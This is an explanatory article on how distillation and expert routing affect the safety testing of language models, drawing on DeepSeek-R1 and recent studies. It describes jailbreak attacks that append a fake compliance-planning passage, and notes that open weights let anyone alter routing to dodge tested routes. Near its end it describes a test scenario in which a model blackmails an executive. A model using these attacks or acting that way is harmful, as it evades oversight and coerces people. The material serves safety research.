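# Safety evaluation of distilled and mixture-of-experts language models

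## How distilled and expert-routed models work, and what a safety test of one claims

Distillation and expert routing both make a large language model cheaper to run. In distillation, a developer trains a student model, usually the smaller of the two, on the outputs of a teacher model. In expert routing, some of a model's layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. A model built this way is called a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, while a dense model uses every parameter on every piece of text. Developers designed most safety tests and monitors for large dense models and would like to reuse the results on the cheaper ones, but whether this is justified depends on details of both techniques.

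A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works.

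The running example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is old by now, but it is useful here because it is an expert-routed teacher with a family of dense students, and DeepSeek published how it made both.

### Three ways to distil a model

The plainest method needs nothing but text. A developer sends prompts to the teacher, keeps the answers, and fine-tunes the student to predict those answers token by token. If the teacher wrote the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ in reply to a prompt $x$, the student's loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

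$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the student's probability for the token that the teacher actually wrote. Anyone who can read the teacher's answers can do this. The price is that a single answer shows nothing of how close the teacher came to writing something else.

Matching output probabilities fills that gap. The student now learns from the teacher's whole distribution over the vocabulary at each position. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its standard form in 2015. With $z_i$ for the teacher's logits and $T$ for a setting called the temperature,

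$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}, \qquad L_{\text{match}} = T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log \frac{p_i^{(T)}}{q_i^{(T)}}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's distribution $p$ and the student's distribution $q$, and it is zero only when the two agree. Raising $T$ flattens both distributions, so unlikely tokens count for more. For three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2% at $T=1$, and 67%, 24% and 9% at $T=2$. The factor $T^2$ makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. In this basic form, the method requires the teacher's logits and a vocabulary that both models share, so an outsider with only a chat window cannot use it.

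In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer itself, and the teacher scores it, supplying its own probabilities at every token. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, name Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as models whose developers use it. A common version of the loss is the KL divergence with the two models swapped:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \sum_k q_k \left( \log q_k - \log p_k \right)$$

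Replacing probability matching with the on-policy loss may matter a good deal for safety. Armandpour and colleagues show that the push on any token's logit is then multiplied by the student's own probability for that token. Suppose a student opens its reply to some harmful request with a refusal 1% of the time, the teacher does so 60% of the time, and there is only one alternative opening. Under probability matching at $T=1$, the push towards refusing is $0.60 - 0.01 = 0.59$. Under the on-policy loss it is about 0.05, a twelfth as much. A single step therefore does little to teach a refusal that the student almost never produces, though many steps may add up.

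The same study suggests that much of the teacher's training signal does not help the student answer correctly. Its diagnostic compares the direction of that signal at each token with the direction that would most raise the student's chance of a correct answer, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. For the smallest student, on a reading test with true-or-false answers, the average was 0.044 on incorrect attempts and 0.011 on correct ones. Some of the rest of the signal reflects stylistic preferences, such as writing "four" where the student writes "4", so the student picks up preferences as well as skill. The study used two very small students and mostly short tasks, so the exact values deserve little weight.

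A developer can apply any of the three losses to all of the student's weights or only to a small add-on, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$, up to a scaling constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, and together they hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% as many. LoRA training runs on modest hardware, and the developer can remove the add-on afterwards. The small number of trained weights doesn't measure how much behaviour changes, because the add-on affects every token the model writes.

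### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for any one token. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company made the students by the first method, which uses text alone. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 samples, for two to three passes through the data. The last column below gives the share of problems each student solved at a single attempt on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. R1 itself solved 79.8%.

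| Student | Model it started from | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% |

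DeepSeek's model card gives the same parameter counts and calls the students "smaller dense models". Ollama, a service that distributes open models, also lists a later student, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The largest student is smaller in total, with about a tenth of R1's parameters, but because it is dense, it uses all 70 billion on every token, nearly twice as many as R1 uses.

Meta had already trained one of the six starting models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to act as an assistant and refuse harmful requests. The other five were base models, which had not had equivalent training.

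DeepSeek trained R1, the students' teacher, in several stages. Two of them used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Only the second of these two stages rewarded harmlessness. The roughly 600,000 reasoning samples for the students came from a checkpoint taken after the first, and DeepSeek kept only those with correct answers. The other 200,000 or so samples came largely from the training data of DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-reasoning sibling. Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the full set. DeepSeek's breakdown has no entry for safety, though the general samples may well include some refusals. The students had no reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the students' scores only in mathematics, science and coding, and its long safety appendix covers the teacher.

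### A mixture-of-experts layer, step by step

Each layer of an ordinary language model has an attention component, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones. Let $u_t$ be the vector that represents token $t$ when it reaches these smaller networks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the following computation, which R1 also uses.

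The router stores one vector $e_i$ for each expert. It multiplies $u_t$ by each of these vectors and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, which gives an affinity score $s_{i,t}$ for each expert. It keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores and drops the rest. It then divides each surviving score by the sum of the survivors, so that the resulting gate values $g_{i,t}$ add up to 1; a dropped expert has a gate value of zero. The layer's output, as *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) writes it, is

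$$h_t = u_t + \sum_{i=1}^{N_s} \text{FFN}^{(s)}_i(u_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{N_r} g_{i,t}\, \text{FFN}^{(r)}_i(u_t)$$

The first sum runs over the $N_s$ shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. The second runs over the $N_r$ routed experts, nearly all of which have a gate value of zero. In DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the router selects 8 of 256 routed experts, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025).

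Unlike a dense layer, a routed layer can swap one subnetwork for another when a score changes slightly. If four routed experts have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $K=2$, the first two run, with gate values of 0.6 and 0.4. If rewording the prompt raises only the third score, to 0.61, the third expert runs instead of the second, with a gate value of about 0.4. When the third score is close to the second, a change of 0.01 can be enough to cause this swap.

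Left alone, routers tend to play favourites. A few experts receive most of the tokens and improve, while the others get too little training, a problem that *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes together with the older remedy, an extra loss term that penalises imbalance. That term works from each expert's share of the traffic,

$$f_i = \frac{N}{K\,n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(\text{token } t \text{ selects expert } i)$$

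over $n$ tokens and $N$ experts, which equals 1 when expert $i$ gets exactly its fair share. The penalty can make the model worse at its actual job. DeepSeek-V3 therefore relies mainly on a bias $b_i$, which the router adds to an expert's score when it selects the top $K$ and leaves out when it computes the gate values. Training nudges the bias up for an expert with too few tokens and down for one with too many:

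$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \eta\,\text{sign}(\bar{n} - n_i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the expert's load, $\bar{n}$ the average load and $\eta$ the size of the nudge. In one comparison in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, the busiest expert carried 94% more than the average load under the penalty and 3% more under the bias, with practically equal prediction quality. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3 keeps a weak balance loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence, though people sometimes describe the model as having none.

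A token's route depends partly on its content and partly on how busy the experts were during training. An auditor can't safely assume that an expert handles one recognisable subject assigned by a designer.

A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by activating only some of its parameters for each token. R1 activates 37 billion of its 671 billion, or 5.5%. Processing a token therefore takes about as much arithmetic as it would in a dense model with 37 billion parameters, but the machine must still hold all 671 billion in memory because the next token may use different ones.

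### How many routes there are

A route through one layer is the set of routed experts that a token visits there. With $K$ chosen out of $N$, the number of possible sets is the binomial coefficient

$$\binom{N}{K} = \frac{N!}{K!\,(N-K)!}$$

Choosing 2 of 8 experts gives 28 possible routes. Choosing 4 of 32 gives 35,960, and choosing 8 of 64 gives 4,426,165,368, more than 100,000 times as many, although both designs activate an eighth of their experts. R1 chooses 8 of 256, which allows at most about 410 trillion routes. The actual number is lower because DeepSeek's designs also limit how many machines a token's experts can be spread across.

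These counts are for one layer, and they multiply across layers. Even the 2-of-8 design has $28^{32}$ routes through 32 such layers, roughly a 2 followed by 46 zeros. Most of these will never occur with real text, because the router is a fixed function of its input and similar tokens get similar scores, but no tester could run them all anyway. A million test tokens can take at most a million distinct routes through a layer. That is plenty to cover 28 possible routes, but only about 0.02% of 4.4 billion.

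### What a safety test measures

A claim that a model "passed its safety tests" can mean different things, depending on the type of test. A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do, such as how often it refuses harmful requests or flatters the user. A safeguard test measures what the whole service blocks, including through any filters around the model. Good results on one type of test don't guarantee good results on another. For example, a model may agree to every request for a working exploit even though it is too weak to write one, while a very capable model may refuse all such requests.

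DeepSeek's own figures separate propensity from safeguards unusually well. The company wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, which made 1,120 questions, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. R1 alone gave unsafe answers to 25.2%. DeepSeek then added what it calls a risk control system: a keyword list flags suspicious conversations, and DeepSeek-V3 reviews the flagged ones and decides whether to retract them. The unsafe share fell to 8.5%, while outright refusals rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. Under jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's training, the gap became enormous:

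| Share of unsafe answers | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% |

The results in the bottom row mostly reflect the filter. The filter is part of DeepSeek's service, so anyone who downloads the weights of R1, or of a student, gets a model without it. In its summary, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, rates the model's inherent safety as moderate, and its safety as superior only with risk control added.

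Safety results also depend on the scoring rule. Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. For reasoning models, testers must also decide whether the written reasoning counts as part of the answer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contains harmful content. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 without risk control earned a safety score of 58.0 when the judge saw only final answers and 35.0 when it also saw the reasoning. Two accurate reports on the same model can therefore differ by 23 points. DeepSeek attributes much of the poor result to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

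A monitor does a related job after release: it watches a deployed model for signs of harm. An output classifier reads the finished answer and labels it, as DeepSeek-V3 does in the risk control system. A reader of written reasoning, which may be a person or another model, looks at the steps that the model writes down before it answers. This can reveal a harmful plan behind an innocent answer, provided that the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. An activation probe ignores text altogether. It takes the vector $h$ of internal activations at some layer and computes

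$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and where a developer has fitted $w$ and $b$ on examples with known labels. The fit is to one model's activations, so a probe has a much closer tie to its model than a text classifier does.

### Two inferences and their premises

If a teacher model passes a safety test, there is some reason to expect its student to pass too, because students inherit a great deal from their teachers. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly by reinforcement learning, it solved 47.0% of the AIME 2024 problems. A student distilled from R1, with the same size and starting model, solved 72.6%. If skill carries over that well, caution may too.

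A safety test of a teacher model supports a claim about its student only if the tester examined the model that produced the training data. This is only partly true of R1, because the published safety results are for the final model, while the reasoning samples came from an earlier checkpoint. The result must also reflect the teacher's weights, since the student does not inherit a filter placed around the teacher. The training data must teach the behaviour in question, either through examples of it or through other examples from which it generalises, and it is doubtful that data made up mostly of mathematics and code would teach refusals. The student's starting model must not have unsafe behaviour or dangerous knowledge that the teacher lacked. If the test measured capability, the student must also be no more capable than its teacher in the tested domain. DeepSeek's experiments do not establish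 whether safety carries over from teacher to student, but Li and colleagues found that the R1 students consistently did worse on safety than the models they started from.

*The routes we tested were safe, so the model is safe.* This claim applies to R1 but not to its dense students, which have no routes. A tester can support it by showing that the test prompts send tokens along the same routes as real use will. If each layer has 28 routes, the tester can check this for each layer separately, but with billions, the tester must instead assume that untested routes behave like tested ones. There is some reason to assume this, since attention and the shared experts serve every route, and two routes may differ in only one expert out of eight. But the assumption fails if refusing depends on a few experts that an unusual prompt can bypass.

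Both versions also assume that the router in use is the one the tester examined. A company that serves a model through its own interface is responsible for keeping the router the same. If the weights are public, as R1's are, anyone who downloads the model can change the router's biases or switch experts off, and the model then runs on routes that the original test may not have covered.

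## Why a student may refuse less than its teacher

A distilled student can refuse less than its teacher, the model it started from, or both. Only comparing the student with its teacher shows whether the teacher's safety results apply to the student. Most experiments instead compare the student with its starting model, because this isolates how distillation changed a model that already refused some requests.

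### What happened to R1's students

Li and colleagues tested 32 open models from thirteen families, and R1's students were one of the three most vulnerable families. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time against the largest student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and 7.9% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In both cases, the testers ended each prompt with a passage that imitated a model starting to plan how it would comply. DeepSeek started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, not Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so part of the gap may have existed before distillation, though probably not all of it.

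In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how often three smaller students gave harmful answers without any such attack passage. They did this before trying to repair the models, and used the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3 as judge. Each of the three columns covers a public set of harmful requests, and the figures are the shares of answers judged harmful.

| R1 student | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
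|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 67.3% | 82.1% | 51.6% |
| 7B | 57.0% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| 8B | 52.3% | 54.0% | 49.7% |

The teacher's own unsafe answers help explain these rates. R1's HarmBench safety score of 58.0 implies that about 42% of its final answers were unsafe. The students seem to have done somewhat worse still, though that comparison is rough because different judges scored the two sets of answers. Small size does not explain the rates, since Qwen3-8B, an ordinary reasoning model from Alibaba, gave harmful answers to only 4.5% of the StrongReject prompts in the same tests.

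One later student, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is an exception. On SORRY-Bench, a larger set of harmful requests, it gave unsafe responses to 9.0% of prompts under a stronger version of the same attack, compared with 16.1% for Qwen3-8B. When the testers moved the passage to the start of the model's own response, both models gave unsafe responses to about 37% of prompts. Li and colleagues describe the effect of distillation on safety as a systematic degradation, which fairly describes the average but not every student.

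The training loss can explain most of this. It counts errors only on the training examples, so if few of those are harmful requests, a student can stop refusing such requests without increasing the loss. Most of R1's students started as base models, so they had few refusals to lose. The Llama-70B student had earlier safety training, so a more likely explanation for its case is that distillation overwrote that training.

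### Harmless data can wear refusals away

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, directly tested the overwriting explanation. They took three small models that already refused harmful requests and distilled a larger model of the same family into each, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. Half of the loss came from the reference answers and half from matching the teacher's output probabilities. They ran each distillation once with plain text and once with the chat template, the special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. All tests used the chat template, as a real service would. The table shows the benchmark on which each student worsened most.

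| Student and test | Before | Distilled on plain text | Distilled with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

These students' training data contained no examples of complying with harmful requests. On AdvBench, whose requests are blunt, attack success rates stayed below 6% even with the chat template, so a developer who ran only that test would have seen little sign of a problem.

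The teacher may not even matter much. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the same students on the reference answers alone, with the chat template and no teacher, Gemma reached 53.2% on SORRY-Bench and Qwen 31.9% on HarmBench, almost the same as after distillation. For these two, further training of any kind seems to do the damage. (Llama is different: it reached 22.5% without a teacher and 39.8% with one.)

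The change also appears in the models' activations. A model that refuses harmful requests tends to have a direction in its activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Distillation with the chat template rotated this direction and made the student worse at distinguishing the two, while distillation on plain text mostly preserved both the direction and the student's ability to distinguish them. A plausible reason is that safety training had tied refusals to the chat format, so new training in that format alters the same internal mechanisms.

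The loss of refusals seems to depend on both the teacher's and the student's format, although Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format drives it. On HarmBench, their figure for Llama was 39.8% when both models used the chat template, compared with 13.4% when only the student did and 11.4% when only the teacher did. This is unfortunate, because most developers would use the chat template for both models by default, and doing so also produced the most useful students.

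### A teacher that refuses and students that don't

One possible remedy is to add harmful requests to the training data, paired with a careful teacher's refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent 28,190 prompts in ten languages from the XSafety collection to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three students to reproduce its answers. They used LoRA, which trained about 0.5% of each student's weights, and made two passes through the data.

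The test used MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. Six of the languages, including Swahili and Javanese, do not appear in the training data. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or incoherent). The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the prompts.

| Student | Before | After, headline run | After, mean of repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 12.4% |
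| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.6% |

Training on the refusals of a safer model made Gemma about four times as likely to give an unsafe answer. Qwen's rise was smaller but consistent across five runs. Llama's apparent rise is not real, since three of its four runs came out below the starting rate. The paper gives a mean of 12.73% for Llama, but the four runs average 12.37%. Llama's share of safe answers did fall, from 77.3% to 73.4% on average, as more answers became incoherent.

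The result holds without LoRA, since Gemma reached 19.8% when Zhang and colleagues trained all of its weights. It also holds in larger students. Llama-2-13B went from 3.2% to 11.6%, Gemma-3-12B from 4.8% to 11.6% and Qwen3-14B from 6.9% to 7.7%. The judge, GPT-4o, was a little stricter than people. In a sample of 300 answers, it called 150 unsafe and people called 136 unsafe. This difference is far too small to explain Gemma's result.

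When asked in Korean about sending anthrax by post, for example, o1-mini refused in a few sentences. The trained Llama student had picked up its teacher's cautious manner but still answered the question, giving advice on handling anthrax phrased as safety precautions and ending with a reminder not to attempt anything illegal.

Zhang and colleagues proposed three causes and tested one, which they call boundary refusals, answers that are technically safe but discuss the harmful subject at length. A classifier model labeled 33.1% of o1-mini's answers boundary refusals, 57.2% simple refusals and 9.7% neither. Training on the simple refusals alone lowered Llama's rate to 5.9% and Qwen's to 4.0%, making both safer than before distillation. Gemma's rate fell to 12.0%, still more than twice its rate before distillation.

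This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters, but weaker evidence about boundary refusals. The filter also removed cases in the "neither" group where o1-mini had complied with a harmful request. So the improvement could come partly from another proposed cause, that students magnify their teacher's rare failures. No experiment in the study separates the two causes. Zhang and colleagues also don't report testing whether the improved students now refuse harmless questions.

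The remaining explanation from Zhang and colleagues is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases earlier learning. They call it the most significant of the three and cite falling scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Llama dropped from 70.4% to 62.6%. But with simple refusals only, Llama scored 61.5% and its unsafe rate more than halved. Forgetting evidently happened in both cases, but the model became less safe in one and safer in the other, so forgetting is a doubtful explanation for the lost refusals.

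A student can also learn how a refusal sounds without learning what should trigger one. A reasoning model like o1-mini works through a request before declining it, but the student here saw only the final text. Experiments by Lee and colleagues give this idea some support. They trained R1's students on refusals with and without the reasoning that led up to them. Their safety score, where lower is better, averages the rates of harmful answers on three tests and the rate of refusing harmless prompts on a fourth, XSTest. Removing the reasoning worsened the score from 29.5 to 44.4 for the 7B student and from 19.1 to 33.7 for the 8B. However, it slightly improved the score of the smallest Qwen3 model, and the students trained without safety reasoning also had to switch between thinking and not thinking, which may itself have worsened their scores.

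The DirectRefusal method trains a model on refusals, each preceded by the same short snippet of reasoning. It cut the 8B student's harmful answers on StrongReject from 54.0% to 0.6%, but the student also refused half of the harmless XSTest prompts, a problem that a test made up only of harmful requests would not detect.

### Stronger teachers don't reliably make safer students

If students refuse less because their teachers are weak, a developer could pick a safer teacher. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested this explanation in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, using seven teachers and six students. The teachers had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and most were themselves distilled from R1. The students had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

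Deliberative alignment is meant to teach the student the reasoning behind a refusal. The developer gives the teacher a request and the written safety policy that covers it, and the teacher reasons about the policy and answers. The developer then removes the policy from the prompt, discards any answer that a safety classifier rejects, and trains the student on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. The student should learn to recall the relevant rule without being given the policy.

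Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts, but their students' safety did not follow the same order. On three sets of jailbreak prompts, certain students of some capable teachers performed poorly, and neither the teacher's size nor its own safety predicted the result. The gaps persisted after a further round of reinforcement learning. Since the classifier had already removed the unsafe answers it could detect, bad examples in the data are unlikely to be the main reason. Weak teachers did predictably reduce general performance, which fell by 48% to 57% in the 14-billion-parameter student trained on the smallest teacher's reasoning.

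Pathmanathan and Huang trace the unsafe answers to the model the student started from. They had each student answer every prompt eight times. On many prompts where a student had given an unsafe answer on a single try, more than half of its eight answers were safe. The student's token probabilities and internal activations were also closer to the starting model's on unsafe answers than on safe ones.

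They then used this resemblance to pick answers, keeping from each set of eight the one on which the student's activations least resembled the original model's. This lowered the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the test, while picking at random changed almost nothing. The result makes it more credible that the original model's behaviour persists beneath the new reasoning, although resemblance alone can't prove that this behaviour causes the failures. The selection also lowered scores by about 8% in mathematics and 11% in general knowledge.

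Inconsistent refusals also make testing harder. Suppose a student gives an unsafe answer to some prompt 20% of the time and refuses otherwise. If a tester samples only one answer, there is an 80% chance that the student will look as safe on that prompt as a teacher that always refuses. Sampling eight answers gives the tester an 83% chance ($1 - 0.8^8$) of seeing at least one unsafe answer.

Training a student on distilled safety data can make it more or less safe, depending on the data. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, training Qwen3-8B on SafeChain, which contains R1's reasoning and answers after safety filtering, raised its share of harmful answers on StrongReject from 4.5% to 39.0%. Training the 8B R1 student on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 carefully selected examples from a larger teacher, lowered its share from 54.0% to 3.5%, but the student also refused 12% of harmless prompts and scored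 about three points lower on reasoning.

### Refusal is only one of several behaviours

The findings above all concern harmful requests. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with instruction-tuned models (ordinary assistants) of matching size and family on six kinds of behaviour. The safety row gives the share of adversarial prompts that the models handled safely. The other figures are averages over the models in each group.

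| Behaviour | Ordinary assistants | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score (higher is better) | 80% | 20% |
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Toxicity, when told to avoid it | 13.5% | 13.8% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped answers, general jailbreak | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Private data leaked, after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |
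| Private data leaked, after examples of leaking | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Declined questions about events after training | 24.5% | 8.2% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 52.5% |
| Refused harmless moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |

Toxicity hardly changed, privacy improved, and stereotyping more than doubled. In the privacy test, the prompt contains people's addresses and card numbers, and the model should not reveal them. Without examples to follow, both groups of models still leaked this information in more than 80% of cases. Kini and colleagues suspect that the stereotyping passed down from the teacher, as some traits do, but a comparison with ordinary assistants can't establish that.

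The distilled models refused far more harmless moral questions and far fewer questions they had no means of answering. A single overall refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of a student's willingness to refuse. A student may refuse too often in one area and too rarely in another, so an evaluator has to test each area.

The word "preserve" in the paper's title needs care when applied to the 1.5B student. In part of their analysis, Kini and colleagues compared that student with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but DeepSeek had trained it from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had no assistant training for distillation to destroy. The comparison still helps someone choosing between an ordinary assistant and a distilled reasoning model of the same size, but it shows less about what distillation removes.

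Kini and colleagues also suggest using KL divergence from the baseline as a warning sign, but their figures show it is imprecise. For the 1.5B student, the divergence was about 27 on harmless moral questions and 357 on toxicity prompts with neutral instructions, even though the distilled models changed least on toxicity. A large divergence may just reflect long reasoning in an unfamiliar style.

### Training a student on its own safe answers

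If both the teacher's influence and the extra training can damage the student, a developer might try to repair it while changing it as little as possible. Lee and colleagues propose ThinkSafe, a method that does this by having the student write its own safety data. They motivate the method with a short mathematical argument.

Let $p(y)$ be the student's probability of giving answer $y$ to some prompt, and let $\alpha$ be the total probability of the answers that a safety classifier accepts, so that $\alpha = P(\text{safe})$. Discarding the rejected answers and rescaling the rest gives the filtered distribution $p^+(y) = p(y)/\alpha$. Now take any distribution $r$ that produces only accepted answers, such as a teacher's filtered answers. On every accepted answer $p(y) = \alpha\, p^+(y)$, so

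$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = \sum_y r(y) \log \frac{r(y)}{\alpha\, p^+(y)} = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+)$$

The term $-\log \alpha$ is the least that any method must change the student to make all its answers safe. The other term is zero only when $r$ equals $p^+$, so $p^+$, the distribution of the student's own filtered answers, is the closest to the original student among all distributions that give only safe answers.

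With $P(\text{safe}) = 0.6$, the smallest possible KL divergence of an always-safe teacher from the student is $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.51 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Suppose the student explains its refusal with probability 0.45, refuses curtly with probability 0.15, and complies otherwise. Filtering out the compliant responses leaves 75% explained refusals and 25% curt ones, which achieves this minimum. A teacher with 25% explained refusals and 75% curt ones is just as safe, but its divergence is 1.06 nats, and more than half of that comes from the difference in style.

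In practice, filtering alone leaves few examples of the prompts the student most needs to train on. One version that Lee and colleagues tried kept a prompt only if five sampled answers were all safe. A prompt with $P(\text{safe}) = 0.6$ has a $0.6^5$, or about 8%, chance of surviving, so the student already handles nearly all the surviving prompts safely. For Qwen3-8B, this version left the four-part safety score at 21.3, slightly worse than the original 19.6 (lower is better).

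ThinkSafe therefore adds an instruction to each harmful prompt while generating the data, telling the student that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The instruction is left out of the training examples. Steering makes accepted answers more common but also changes their relative proportions, so their distribution is no longer exactly $p^+$. For each accepted answer, let $w$ be the factor by which steering multiplies its probability, and let $V$ be the variance of $w$ under $p^+$ divided by the square of its mean. Lee and colleagues prove that steering adds at most $\log(1+V)$ to the KL divergence for that prompt. If steering moves the example above to 0.60 explained and 0.30 curt, $V$ is about 0.037 and the limit is 0.036 nats. The actual increase is 0.017 nats, and the share of safe answers rises from 60% to 90%.

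The proof covers only how far the training target lies from the original student. It doesn't guarantee that ThinkSafe beats a teacher, whose answers might lie closer to the student, or that refusals will generalise to new prompts when the KL divergence is small. Both have to be tested by experiment, and the results are mostly good. Harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 35.1% to 9.1% for Qwen3-8B, while its reasoning scores rose slightly. For R1's 8B student they fell from 52.3% to 27.1%, with reasoning practically unchanged, and it refused only 1.6% of harmless prompts. On the smallest Qwen3 model, the procedure took about three hours, compared with 21 for reinforcement learning, which ended with a worse safety score.

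After ThinkSafe, R1's students still gave harmful answers to 74.1% (1.5B), 41.9% (7B) and 26.5% (8B) of the StrongReject prompts. STAR-1 did much better on the 8B student, so self-generated data is not always the safest choice. The true rates may be higher than measured, because Llama-Guard-3 both selected the training answers and judged the students on these tests, so it could miss the same kinds of harmful answers both times.

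Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the student already knowing, from earlier safety training, which requests are harmful. This may not be true of a student that began as a base model, as most of R1's did. They also tested only single prompts and LoRA training, so their results don't show how a repaired student behaves in a long conversation or when it can use tools.

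## How a teacher's habits pass to a student through ordinary training data

A student can lose refusals that its teacher showed in testing, and it can also pick up habits that nobody meant to pass on. Deleting the training examples that show a habit does little to prevent this, and in June 2026 the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind published an informal research update on why. The results are preliminary, but the experiments separate the teacher's influence from that of the prompts and the student's starting model, which a plain comparison of teacher and student can't do.

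### Three traits of Gemini models

The team chose three traits that, by its account, fine-tuned Gemini models have and other models lack. One is date confusion, in which the model's reasoning or answer expresses doubt that the year is really 2026. To measure it, the team used 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often this doubt appeared.

The blackmail test is a modified version of a contrived scenario from the AI company Anthropic. A model handles a company's email, learns that an executive is having an affair, and could use this as leverage. The score is the share of runs in which it does.

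To test for distress, the tester repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and a second model rates the negative emotion in the first model's replies from 0 to 10. The rating measures only the emotion expressed in the text, not whether the model feels anything.

### Same prompts, different teachers

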